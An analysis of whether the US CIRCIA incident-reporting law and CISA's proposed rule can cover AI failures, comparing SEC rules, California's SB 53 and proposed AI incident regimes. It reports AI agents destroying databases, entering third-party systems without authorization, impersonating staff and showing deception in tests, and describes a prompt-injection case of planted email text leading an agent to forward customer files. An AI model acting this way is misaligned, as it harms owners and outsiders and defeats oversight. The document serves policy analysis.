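# Whether CIRCIA's definition of a substantial cyber incident can capture AI failures

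## What CIRCIA requires and what it counts as a substantial cyber incident

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is a United States federal law that will require many companies and public bodies in sectors such as energy, health care, banking and water to report serious cyber incidents. They will report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. The requirement has not taken effect because CISA is still writing the detailed rule.

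Congress wrote CIRCIA with hackers in mind, and it is unclear how much of the law applies to AI failures. If an intruder breaks into a power company's network and corrupts the AI model that forecasts demand, and the company loses its scheduling software for two days, that is a cyber incident on any reading. If a bank's lending model turns down qualified applicants from one neighbourhood far more often than from others, the applicants are harmed, but a security team would find no incident to investigate. Nobody broke in, every server is running, and the software is working as the bank built it. Other cases are harder to classify, such as an AI agent (a system that takes actions on computers, like running code or changing files) that deletes a database it had permission to edit. Classifying these cases requires examining each part of the legal definition.

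### The attacks behind the law and the duty it creates

Two attacks did much to get CIRCIA passed. In one, attackers slipped malware into legitimate updates of Orion, a product of the software company SolarWinds, so that customers installed it themselves. In the other, attackers compromised Kaseya, which manages computer systems for other businesses, and used its access to spread ransomware. CISA's proposed rule of 4 April 2024, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, called such incidents "major drivers" of the Act. By CISA's count, more than three dozen federal reporting requirements already existed, but each served its own industry or purpose, and no single agency could see attacks across all the critical sectors.

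Section 681b of Title 6 of the U.S. Code requires a covered entity to report a covered cyber incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" that one has occurred. The entity must also report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the ransomware attack does not qualify as a covered incident. After its first report, it must send updates when substantial new information emerges, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. If an entity does not report, CISA can request information, issue a subpoena and refer the matter to the Attorney General. The law protects reports from public disclosure and gives those who file them some protection from liability.

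### From "incident" to "covered cyber incident"

Everything then depends on what a covered cyber incident is, and the answer comes in layers.

The definition of a substantial cyber incident builds on the word "incident", which section 650 defines for several cybersecurity laws. It means any event that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system, or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the data it holds. Information security exists to protect these three properties. A thief who copies patient records off a hospital server damages their confidentiality. If the thief also changes the dosages in the records, that damages their integrity. A flood of junk traffic that stops doctors from opening the records takes away their availability.

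The proposed rule defines "information system" broadly, as a set of information resources organised to collect, process, use or share information, including the control systems that run factories and pipelines. A deployed AI model, with the servers and data around it, fits this definition, so the law does not exclude an AI failure merely because it involves AI.

CIRCIA's own term, "cyber incident", is narrower because section 681 of the U.S. Code borrows the older definition of "incident" but excludes occurrences that "imminently, but not actually," jeopardize systems or information. (Section 681 still cites section 659 for the older definition, but a later law redirects that reference to section 650, where the definition is now.) A cyber incident must therefore actually jeopardize a system or its information, and do so without lawful authority. Whether an AI system's own mistake can meet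 that last condition is the most contested point in applying CIRCIA to AI.

The next layer is the "substantial cyber incident". Congress left this term undefined but set minimum requirements for it, and CISA reads them as a floor: the agency may demand more before an incident counts as substantial, but it may not accept less. Its proposal stays close to that floor. A cyber incident would become substantial if it led to any one of four impacts:

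1. The covered entity's information system or network suffers a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. There is a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of the entity's operational systems and processes.
3. The incident disrupts the entity's ability to do business, run industrial operations or deliver goods or services.
4. Someone gains unauthorized access to the entity's systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider or other data host, or through a compromise of the supply chain.

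An organisation must report a "covered cyber incident", which is a substantial cyber incident that a covered entity experiences. CISA could have added a further test to this definition but chose not to, because it thought a second test would only complicate matters.

### How bad an incident has to be

To decide whether a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability is substantial, CISA would look at its type, volume, impact and duration. A public website going down for a few minutes would normally not qualify. The same outage might qualify at a webmail provider, whose website is its product. Lasting access by an intruder would normally count as a substantial loss of confidentiality. Brief access could also count if it reached something valuable, such as the server that controls logins across a network.

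The safety impact covers more than its wording suggests. CISA does not limit "operational systems and processes" to industrial machinery, and its examples include false emergency alerts and a cyber incident that significantly increases the potential for a release of hazardous material. The second example doesn't require an actual release, so increased danger can itself be the impact if a cyber incident caused it. This matters for AI systems that control physical equipment, where the concern is often an accident that has not happened yet.

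The statute does not attach a qualifier such as "serious" to business disruption, but CISA infers one because the whole definition concerns *substantial* incidents. A short outage of one business system would therefore not normally qualify. However, unauthorized access through a supplier would count even if the intrusion were minor. CISA's reasoning goes back to SolarWinds. A compromise may look trivial at each of a thousand customers and still be a national problem, and CISA can only see its breadth if all of them report.

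An incident counts only if one of the listed impacts actually occurred. The rule would therefore not normally cover blocked phishing emails, failed logins or malware that antivirus software catches in time. A federal council set up to harmonise reporting rules had proposed a broader standard definition, under which an incident still under investigation would count if it "could reasonably lead to" a listed impact. CISA left those words out because CIRCIA requires "the occurrence of" an impact. It acknowledged good policy reasons for both approaches, so the omission does not mean CISA sees no value in knowing about near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

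The proposal also states that the first three impacts count "regardless of cause". The phrase applies only to events that are already *cyber incidents*, so it does not by itself cover a buggy model or a runaway agent. CISA's explanation is mostly about attackers' methods. The agency did not want the duty to report to depend on whether someone got in by phishing, through a known flaw or through a supplier.

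### What the proposal excludes

Congress required two of the proposed definition's three exclusions. CISA added the other, which covers lawfully authorised activity by federal, state, local, tribal or territorial governments, such as a search under a warrant.

One of these exclusions removes events that an entity causes "in good faith" in response to a specific request by the system's owner or operator. CISA gives two examples: an authorised penetration test (a mock attack that looks for weaknesses) that accidentally does damage, and a contractor who causes an outage by misconfiguring a device while working within its contract. The request has to come first, so the exclusion does not apply to a researcher who breaks in uninvited and then reports the flaw. Nor does it apply when a company shuts down its own network in good faith to contain ransomware, because the attack that prompted the shutdown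 was not carried out in good faith.

The remaining exclusion applies to threats of disruption made for extortion. If a criminal threatens to take down a network but never does, there is no covered incident, though a victim who pays must still report the payment within 24 hours.

### Who has to report

A covered entity must belong to one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors set out in a 2013 presidential directive. Under the proposed rule, an organisation in one of these sectors qualifies if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's size limit for its industry or meets any of a list of sector criteria, which apply regardless of size. These criteria cover, for example, hospitals with 100 or more beds, community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, local governments with populations of 50,000 or more, and companies that knowingly supply information technology to the federal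 government. Whether an AI developer qualifies depends on the developer.

An organisation that qualifies must report substantial incidents on any of its systems, including those it does not regard as critical. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover 316,244 entities and produce 210,525 reports between 2023 and 2033, or about two for every three entities. It estimated the total cost at $2.6 billion, of which industry would pay a little over half. These figures date from 2024 and will change if the final rule covers fewer organisations.

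### The kinds of AI failure at issue

"AI failure" is a loose term. It takes in any event in which someone attacks or misuses an AI system, or in which the system malfunctions, misbehaves, produces harmful output or proves dangerously capable. Different failures run into different parts of the definition:

- Attacks on AI systems. Someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), tampers with its training data, or plants instructions in a document so that an agent will follow them. These come closest to what Congress had in view.
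- Malfunction and misbehaviour. An agent wipes a database it was allowed to edit, or finds a way around a restriction in order to finish its task. Information may be gone for good, and the difficulty is "without lawful authority".
- Biased or wrong output. The bank's lending model belongs here, as does a diagnostic tool that misses tumours. The computers and the data on them may be in perfect order, which makes it hard to point to any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
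- Dangerous capabilities. A developer's tests reveal before release that a model can find and exploit software flaws, or give useful help with a biological weapon. No system has come to harm yet, and CIRCIA asks for actual jeopardy and an actual impact.
- Misuse. A criminal uses a model that works as designed to break into a hospital. The hospital may well have a covered cyber incident. The company that made the model may have nothing to report, because none of the four impacts fell on it.

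### Where the rule stands

These requirements rest partly on a proposed rule. CIRCIA gave CISA 18 months after proposing the rule to finalize it, but CISA missed that deadline in early October 2025. By then, the government's regulatory agenda had moved the expected date to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). On 13 February 2026, CISA announced town halls to gather outside views on "refining the scope and burden" of the rule. It did not reopen the formal comment period, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted. A lapse in the Department of Homeland Security's funding then delayed the meetings until June, and the target for the final rule moved to September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

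Many speakers at the town halls wanted CISA to drop the size criterion, and several warned of over-reporting. CISA did not commit to changes on either point, but it kept asking speakers for specific wording and objective criteria. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, took these requests as a sign that CISA was considering targeted clarifications, and they expected the requirements to stay much as proposed. The three lawyers made this informed guess before the final text went to the White House.

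CISA sent the text there for review on 1 October 2026. Five days later, the law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the draft was not public and that outsiders could not tell how far CISA had changed it. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Such reviews can take up to 90 days, which would run to 30 December. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and everyone else may do so voluntarily. CISA released a more detailed reporting form on 9 November but did not say whether it would be used for CIRCIA. The form's questions about the type of incident cover hacking, malware, insiders and social engineering, none of which fits well when a model fails on its own.

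The final rule could still change a lot, especially the list of covered entities. But CISA cannot alter the phrase "without lawful authority", the requirement of actual jeopardy, the 72-hour period or two of the three exclusions, because they are in the statute. The four impacts are already close to the lowest threshold that Congress allowed, so CISA could narrow what counts as a substantial cyber incident considerably but could widen it very little.

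## Whether an AI system's own mistake is "without lawful authority"

When an AI agent deletes its owner's database, the information is gone and the business may stop operating, so the event can easily have one of the four impacts. Whether the owner must report it depends on the words "without lawful authority", which CISA's proposed rule repeats from the statute but does not define.

The proposal also contains two statements, on the same page of the Federal Register, that seem to conflict. A substantial cyber incident includes any cyber incident "regardless of cause", yet a covered entity that knows the cause with certainty has to report only if someone "perpetrated" the incident without lawful authority. A reader who saw only the first statement might think that a company must report every software failure that halts its work.

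The phrase "regardless of cause" need not bring an AI system's own mistake within the definition, because it applies only to events that are already cyber incidents, and so already without lawful authority. Similarly, a tax on "any imported car, regardless of make" does not apply to cars built at home. CISA could hardly use the phrase to remove the authority condition, since that condition comes from Congress. The causes that CISA lists after the phrase are all compromises or attacks. The list is open-ended, but a machine failing on its own would be an odd addition to it.

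### Two readings

None of CISA's 15 examples of incidents likely or unlikely to qualify involves an AI system. Fein and colleagues' summary of the June 2026 town halls mentions neither AI nor lawful authority. The argument therefore has to rest on the legal text and on what CISA wrote about human mistakes. Two readings are possible.

The narrow reading goes like this:

1. Lawful authority is something that a person or an organisation has or lacks. Software cannot hold it.
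2. To decide whether an event was without lawful authority, one therefore looks at the people behind it.
3. A company that puts an agent on its own systems and gives it credentials authorises what the agent does there.
4. If the agent makes a mistake, and no outsider or disloyal employee had a hand in it, everyone involved had authority. There was no cyber incident.

CISA's word "perpetrated" supports this reading because it suggests a wrongdoer. The law's purpose supports it too. Section 681a of the U.S. Code directs CISA's cybersecurity centre to use the reports to identify the tactics that "adversaries" use to get past security controls. The centre would learn nothing about adversaries from a report of an agent's mistake, although the same section also mentions assessing how well those controls work.

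The third premise is the weak one. A firm that hires a bookkeeper authorises her to keep the books, not to empty the account. CISA takes the same view of people who misuse access. Its list of likely reportable incidents includes the intentional removal of sensitive data by "unauthorized downloading to a flash drive", which an employee with a valid login could do.

The broad reading starts from that point:

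1. Authority comes with limits, which the owner sets through instructions, permissions and policies.
2. Under the statute, the occurrence must *jeopardize* a system or its information without lawful authority. The condition attaches to the harm, so a valid login does not settle the matter.
3. Permission to use a database is not permission to destroy it.
4. An agent that destroys the database has gone beyond what the owner allowed, and the harm was without lawful authority.

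The best evidence for this reading is the good-faith exclusion, which CISA applies to a contractor who causes an outage by misconfiguring a device. The contractor was authorised and made an honest mistake. If such a mistake could never be a cyber incident, there would be nothing to exclude. However, exclusions sometimes only make explicit what a definition already implies. CISA describes its separate exclusion for lawful government activity this way, as giving "further clarity" on what "without lawful authority" means.

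The broad reading would also make the phrase exclude very little. If every harm that the owner did not want is "without lawful authority", then so is every serious crash and every administrator's typing error. The good-faith exclusion would then treat the same mistake differently depending on who ran the agent. It covers an "entity" that responds to someone else's request, so it fits an outside vendor whose agent wrecks a client's records, but it fits much less well when the client runs the same agent itself. It is hard to believe that Congress wanted to require a report of the in-house mistake but not of the vendor's.

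CISA is therefore more likely to apply the narrow reading to a plain malfunction. The broad reading is more persuasive when the agent crossed a limit that somebody had set, because its supporters can point to that limit instead of arguing that every unwelcome result lacks authority.

### A faulty update that customers had agreed to receive

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a defective software update that caused computers running certain Microsoft operating systems to fail around the world. CrowdStrike said the cause was not malicious. The outage did not involve AI, but it is a clear example of authorised software causing damage that looks unauthorised.

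Thousands of organisations had agreed to CrowdStrike's automatic updates and wanted them, as the law firm Cooley stressed in *SEC reporting implications for publicly traded companies*. Cooley was writing about a different federal rule, but the fact matters just as much under CIRCIA. On the narrow reading, nobody acted without authority, so there was no cyber incident. On the broad reading, there was one, because customers had agreed to receive working updates, not to lose the use of their computers.

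Even then, customers would probably not have had to report. CrowdStrike's position resembles that of the contractor in CISA's example who misconfigures a device. Consent to all future updates may not amount to a "specific request", but the contractor qualifies merely by working within the terms of a contract. An AI company that sends a bank a faulty new version of a model under a similar agreement would be in much the same position.

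### Agents that delete what they could reach

In July 2026 an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (the title begins with the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

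No outsider took part. On the narrow reading, the developer authorised the agent's work, including its errors, and a company in the same position would have nothing to report. On the broad reading, permission to work on the databases did not include permission to destroy the live one. But this is a poor case for the broad reading, because the agent had unrestricted rights and therefore few limits to exceed. The developer presumably expected the live data to survive, but that expectation was unspoken, which makes it a weak basis for a legal limit.

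A different instruction could change the answer. Suppose a water utility tells its agent never to touch the live billing system, but the agent's credentials open that system and the agent wipes it. The utility can now show exactly which limit the agent crossed, so under the broad reading there is a fairly convincing case that the agent acted without lawful authority. Under the narrow reading, the agent still had authority because the utility deployed it and supplied the credentials. Someone applying the broad reading would also have to decide whether a written instruction limits an agent's authority in the same way as a technical block. A clear order from a manager would normally be enough to limit a human employee's authority.

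How the agent got its access also matters. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had been given access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the coding tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. If an agent uses a password that its owner supplied for the task, the owner has clearly consented to the access. If it uses a password it found in an unrelated file, the owner has consented to much less, and the narrow reading's third premise starts to look false.

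### Agents that enter systems nobody opened to them

The two readings differ much less when an agent enters somebody else's computers. A company can authorise an agent to act on the company's own systems but not on somebody else's, because the company has no authority over those to delegate.

Several such cases came to light in 2026. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its model had accessed third-party systems without authorization. The company had attributed the earlier incidents to failures in its testing environment, according to *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026). *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in August UK researchers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by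 Anthropic and OpenAI agents in cyber tests that involved real external systems. The tests were permissive, so the count is a poor guide to how often agents do this in ordinary use.

In an incident like Anthropic's, the developer had permitted a test, but the owner of the outside system had not permitted any access. Under the broad reading, this is plainly an event without lawful authority. The narrow reading should give the same answer, because the people behind the agent had no right to enter the system either. The statutory definition of a cyber incident does not require intent. A defender of the narrowest reading could still argue that nobody "perpetrated" an intrusion the developer did not intend, but that word comes from an explanatory passage by CISA, which cannot add a requirement to the statute.

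A developer might have a better argument under the good-faith exclusion. CISA considers a cloud provider that authorises a mock attack on its own systems and accidentally takes down software that its customers need. Neither the provider nor the customers would have to report, because the owner of the system through which the incident occurred had requested the test. An AI developer could argue that it too had authorised a test on its own systems, which accidentally affected others. The comparison is strained, because the cloud provider's customers lose a service they rely on, whereas the agent breaks into systems that were never part of the test. Still, CISA wrote its explanation with human testers in mind, and its wording leaves the point open to dispute.

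Lack of authority alone does not make an event a substantial cyber incident. In October 2026 agents involved in an outside alignment evaluation probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Nobody had authorised this, but a covered entity in Epoch AI's place would probably have had nothing to report, because CISA does not normally count failed attempts.

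The two readings also give different answers when an agent acts outside its assigned task within a single company. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent gets into the payroll server. On the narrow reading, the hospital's authority covers the whole episode because it owns both systems, but on the broad reading, the agent has exceeded its authority, which was limited to scheduling.

### Instructions planted by an outsider

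An insurer might use an agent that reads incoming email and can look up customer files. A criminal could send a message with hidden text that instructs the agent to forward the files to an outside address. If the agent did so, every step would use permissions the insurer gave it.

This is the easiest of the four cases. The criminal is the person behind the event and had no authority to obtain the files, which satisfies the narrow reading. The insurer never allowed the agent to send customer files to strangers, which satisfies the broad one. The good-faith exclusion does not help the insurer, because the request came from a criminal. As CISA intended, the phrase "regardless of cause" makes it irrelevant that the attacker manipulated an agent instead of deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw, as in older attacks. The same reasoning applies if the attacker tampers with the model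 before the insurer installs it.

Proving what happened may be harder than settling the legal question. An agent can follow a harmful instruction that no attacker planted, such as an old note telling staff to clear out a folder. If it deletes current records as a result, the case is again an ordinary deletion. The activity logs might look much the same as in an attack, with an authorised agent reading a document and then using its own credentials.

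### When nobody knows the cause yet

CISA anticipated that victims would often be unsure what had happened. A covered entity must report if one of the impacts has occurred and it has a "reasonable belief" that the cause was activity without lawful authority, even if it has not confirmed the cause. A few lines later CISA states a looser test, under which a reasonable belief that the incident *may* have been perpetrated without lawful authority is enough. CISA reasons that if companies could wait until they had confirmed an attack, its warnings would reach other potential victims too late.

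An AI malfunction may therefore be reportable until somebody diagnoses it. A power company might find its maintenance database empty one morning and trace the deletion to its AI agent's account. A thief may have stolen the agent's credentials, someone may have planted instructions, or the agent may have made a mistake. If the evidence gives the company reason to believe that an outsider may be responsible, the 72-hour period begins. If engineers establish within that time that the agent acted alone, the company no longer has to report, on the narrow reading. If they need a week, the company has to report first and correct the report later. According to Fein and colleagues, CISA pointed to such supplemental reports when speakers at the town halls complained about the 72-hour limit.

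But an unexplained failure does not automatically create a reasonable belief. A company whose agent has made the same mistake twice before may have good grounds to suspect the same mistake again. Inside Cybersecurity's *CrowdStrike urges CISA to develop guidance for determining ‘reasonable belief’* reports that CrowdStrike's comments to CISA asked for guidance on what should count as a reasonable belief, while the agency was still preparing its proposal.

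CISA would therefore get a skewed sample of AI failures, because it would hear about some malfunctions at companies with poor logs and slow investigations but miss the same malfunctions at companies that diagnose them quickly. The rule also gives companies a reason to accept the first innocent explanation they find, and an agent can supply one immediately. In Antipov's case, the agent reported that it was to blame. That report is useful evidence, but it falls far short of showing the cause "with certainty", especially as Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes agents whose behaviour in the UK evaluation gave reason to distrust them. A company would need to check an agent's account against independent logs before using it as a reason not to report.

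### How the SEC treats accidents

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies disclose to investors, uses the phrase "unauthorized occurrence" instead of "without lawful authority". Its 2023 rule defines a cybersecurity incident as such an occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardizes those systems or the information on them. When a commenter asked whether this covered accidents such as chance technology outages, the SEC kept the word "unauthorized" and explained that, in general, "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even with no confirmed malicious activity.

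The SEC's general sentence about accidents is close to the broad reading, and CISA's proposal has no equivalent. But the SEC's example was a company that accidentally exposes customer data, allowing unauthorised access. Cooley pointed out that this does not settle whether an accident counts when nobody gains access to anything. The firm argued that the CrowdStrike outage should not count, because customers had authorised the update and counting it would also bring in routine software failures, but it called the question unsettled. An AI agent that publishes patient records by mistake fits the SEC's example well. It is disputed whether mistakenly deleting them would count, although the SEC's general sentence favours including it.

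A broad definition also creates fewer problems for the SEC, because its rule requires a company to disclose an incident only if it is material, meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors lose money whether a criminal or a faulty AI agent destroys the records, while CISA mainly wants to learn how attackers operate and warn their next targets. The SEC noted that its definition, like CIRCIA's, focuses on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but it declined to align the two further. The SEC's view of accidents does not bind CISA, so a listed power company whose agent erased vital records might have to tell its shareholders about an event that it could lawfully keep from CISA.

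## The arguments for stretching, amending or replacing the definition

CIRCIA covers only events that actually jeopardize a computer system or the information on it, which a biased decision or a newly discovered dangerous capability does not do. It may also leave out an agent's mistakes, because everyone involved had authority. People who want such failures reported to the government could ask CISA to interpret the definition more broadly, ask Congress to rewrite it, or ask for a separate reporting system for AI.

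### Stretching the definition by rule or guidance

The case for stretching the definition is largely practical. CIRCIA will come with a deadline, a form, subpoena powers and staff, which a new system for AI would need to have built from scratch. The definition also suits unfamiliar attacks, such as instructions planted for an AI agent to read, because it doesn't depend on the technique used. CISA reasoned that a fixed list of techniques would keep it from learning about new ones.

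The closest thing to official support is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the plan's call to build AI incident response into "existing incident response doctrine". That passage is about how organisations respond to incidents, not what they must report. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, read the recommendation as mostly concerned with security incidents. The plan therefore supports using CIRCIA for attacks on AI much more strongly than for AI malfunctions.

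Legal protection is another reason to use the existing channel. A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that such a report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. CIRCIA deals with part of this problem. Under section 681e of the U.S. Code, public-records laws do not apply to the reports, courts and regulators cannot accept them as evidence, and filing one does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Regulators generally may not act against a company using information they obtained solely through its report. When CISA shares what it learned with industry or the public, it must conceal which victim reported it.

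These protections cover only the report itself and any documents the company created solely to prepare it. If a hospital reports that an attacker corrupted its diagnostic model, a patient's lawyer cannot obtain the report but can still demand the system logs and the engineers' emails. The patient can also sue over the harm.

There is a worse gap for AI failures. Voluntary reports to CISA are also protected, but section 681c of the U.S. Code provides only for voluntary reports of "cyber incidents or ransom payments". A bank that volunteered a report on its biased lending model could not be sure of any protection. If CISA issued guidance inviting such reports, it would be asking companies to take a legal risk it has no power to remove.

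CISA also cannot widen the definition to cover such failures, because it may not go below the statutory minimum. An advocate of stretching could argue that any serious disruption qualifies, including one caused by a faulty model, but a court seems unlikely to accept this. The argument relies on Congress's list of minimum requirements, which includes "a disruption of business or industrial operations". This item does not repeat the words "cyber incident", although the item before it uses them. But the list describes what a substantial *cyber incident* must involve, so it applies only to events that are already cyber incidents. The same item also refers to disruption "against" a system or network, which describes an attack much better than a malfunction.

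Guidance could still help within these limits. CISA could publish examples involving stolen weights, poisoned training data and manipulated agents. It could also add questions about AI to its reporting form, which, as Mascellino reports, now draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. And it could say more about agents that break into other people's systems. In October 2026, CISA joined NIST and the National Security Agency in publishing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of voluntary practices for developers. The document states that an agent could "cause a cybersecurity incident" by compromising an outside system without authorisation or direction. It does not interpret CIRCIA, but it relies on a definition that also contains the words "without lawful authority". Repeating the point in CIRCIA guidance would remove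 much of the doubt about such cases.

### Too many reports, and too many places to send them

According to Fein and colleagues, some speakers at the June 2026 town halls warned that the definition could already inundate CISA with low-value information. CISA had argued in 2024 that the statutory thresholds were high enough to keep out routine incidents. But in the same document it encouraged companies unsure about a threshold to report anyway or contact the agency, which gives the warning some support.

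The complaint is a weak objection to covering attacks on AI, since these would have to cause the same serious impacts as any other attack to be covered. It is a much stronger objection to covering malfunctions, because a language model can give thousands of wrong answers a day and the company running it may not know which ones did damage.

Supporters of a single reporting channel can reply that separate systems create a different burden. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

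To limit duplicate reports, CIRCIA exempts a company from reporting to CISA if it must give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. However, as Fein and colleagues noted, CISA's proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. A single reporting channel does not yet exist even for ordinary cyber incidents, so the prospect of sparing companies duplicate reports is a weak reason to bring AI failures under CIRCIA.

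### Amending CIRCIA

Congress could do what CISA cannot. The best argument for amending the law is that a town without water is in the same trouble whether an attacker or a faulty agent shut down the pumps. A common duty would also help when nobody knows the cause yet, because the utility could report the failure without first deciding which kind it was. To get there, Congress would have to change several parts of the law:

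- Authority. It could drop the words "without lawful authority" for AI systems, or declare that an agent lacks authority whenever it exceeds its operator's instructions. It would do better to make this change in section 681, which belongs to CIRCIA, than in section 650, whose definition serves other cybersecurity laws as well.
- Actual impact. Covering near misses would mean removing both the exclusion of events that only "imminently" jeopardize a system and the requirement that an impact occur.
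- Covered entities. The duty falls only on an organisation that itself "experiences" the incident, which leaves out a developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital. When it decides whom to cover, CISA must also consider how likely a malicious actor is to target an organisation, which has no bearing on whether that organisation's models are biased.
- The contents of a report. The U.S. Code calls for the vulnerabilities exploited, the tactics used and, where possible, the identity of those responsible. A malfunction may involve none of these. The model form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for other things, such as the model's version, its intended and actual use, how autonomously it was working and which outside tools it could reach.

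With these changes, the reports could lose their clear purpose, which is to expose attackers' methods. Once the rule takes effect, CISA must brief congressional leaders every month on trends in attacks, and mixing in reports of biased models and agents' mistakes would make those trends harder to see.

CIRCIA's protections for reports would also cause problems. Federal agencies may use the reports only for a short list of purposes, mostly to do with cyber threats, crime and specific dangers to people. If a bank reported a discriminatory lending model, its regulator could not ordinarily use that report to make the bank fix the model. Congress could lift the restriction, but companies might then become less candid about attacks as well. Congress could avoid that by separating reports of AI failures from reports of attacks, but this would amount to creating a second reporting regime within CIRCIA.

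Agarwal and Nene (2025) make a more favourable case for adding AI failures to an existing regime. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, they found that India's telecommunications rules cover cyberattacks and data breaches but not a model that gradually gets worse at managing a network, or a spam filter that blocks legitimate messages. They argue that a country without a general AI law should add such failures to its sector rules and have an existing government body collect the reports. The European Union's AI Act has a general reporting duty, but they consider its threshold of "serious and irreversible disruption" to critical infrastructure too high to catch a slow decline in service.

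Agarwal and Nene's definition covers events that cause disruption, misuse of network resources, bias, unpredictable outcomes or harm, "whether through malicious intent or unintentional actions". Including unintentional actions would solve CIRCIA's authority problem. The definition is very broad, though, since almost any AI system sometimes produces an unpredictable outcome. Agarwal and Nene would require reports only of high-risk failures, so the scope of the requirement would depend heavily on how the regulator defines high risk.

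The study is a legal analysis and a proposal, so it cannot show how such reporting works in practice. Its approach also suits telecoms better than CIRCIA. A telecoms regulator already oversees the service that customers receive and can act when a model degrades it. CISA has no comparable role in lending or medicine. The Indian approach is therefore a better argument for adding AI failures to the rules of individual sectors, where a regulator knows the industry, than for adding them all to CIRCIA.

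### Definitions written for AI

A separate regime would need its own definition of an incident, and the existing proposals differ a good deal in what they would catch.

Wei and Heim define incidents by harm, counting events that harmed someone in the real world and events that could have but did not. An agent's deletion of a database qualifies whether or not the agent had authority, and so does a biased lending decision, which they would class as a "rights incident". A dangerous capability that testers find in the laboratory is instead a hazard in their terms, meaning a condition that could lead to an incident later, and it may need a separate reporting channel. Their study excludes attacks on AI systems, so their definition would supplement CIRCIA's definition and could not replace it.

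The main argument for including near misses is that there are many more of them to learn from than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. But they do not claim that their definition is ready to become law, and they warn that vague thresholds help companies avoid reporting. When some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, companies did not disclose breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key.

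Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). This would be a structured argument that the model does not pose a serious threat. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

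Suppose the case claims that the model cannot help someone without security training find and exploit software flaws. If an outside researcher shows after release that it can, the developer has an incident to report, even though nobody has been attacked. This is the main advantage of Ortega's definition over CIRCIA's. Its weakness is that the developer writes the claims, so a company that makes few or vague claims would have fewer incidents to report, unless the government reviewed the case before release. The proposal also focuses on extreme threats from publicly released models, so it would not cover a biased lending model or an ordinary deletion.

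### California's list of events

California chose to list the events. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. As enacted in September 2025, it defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
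2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for certain dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident.
3. Developers lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

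The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

| Event | CIRCIA | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a frontier model's weights | Yes, if the developer is a covered entity and the loss is substantial | Only if someone dies or suffers injury, or catastrophic harm follows |
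| A utility's agent deletes billing data against instructions | Disputed | No |
| A bank's lending model is biased | No | No |
| A test reveals a dangerous capability | No | No |
| A model deceives its developer to escape monitoring | Not without an actual impact on a covered entity's systems | Yes, if it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

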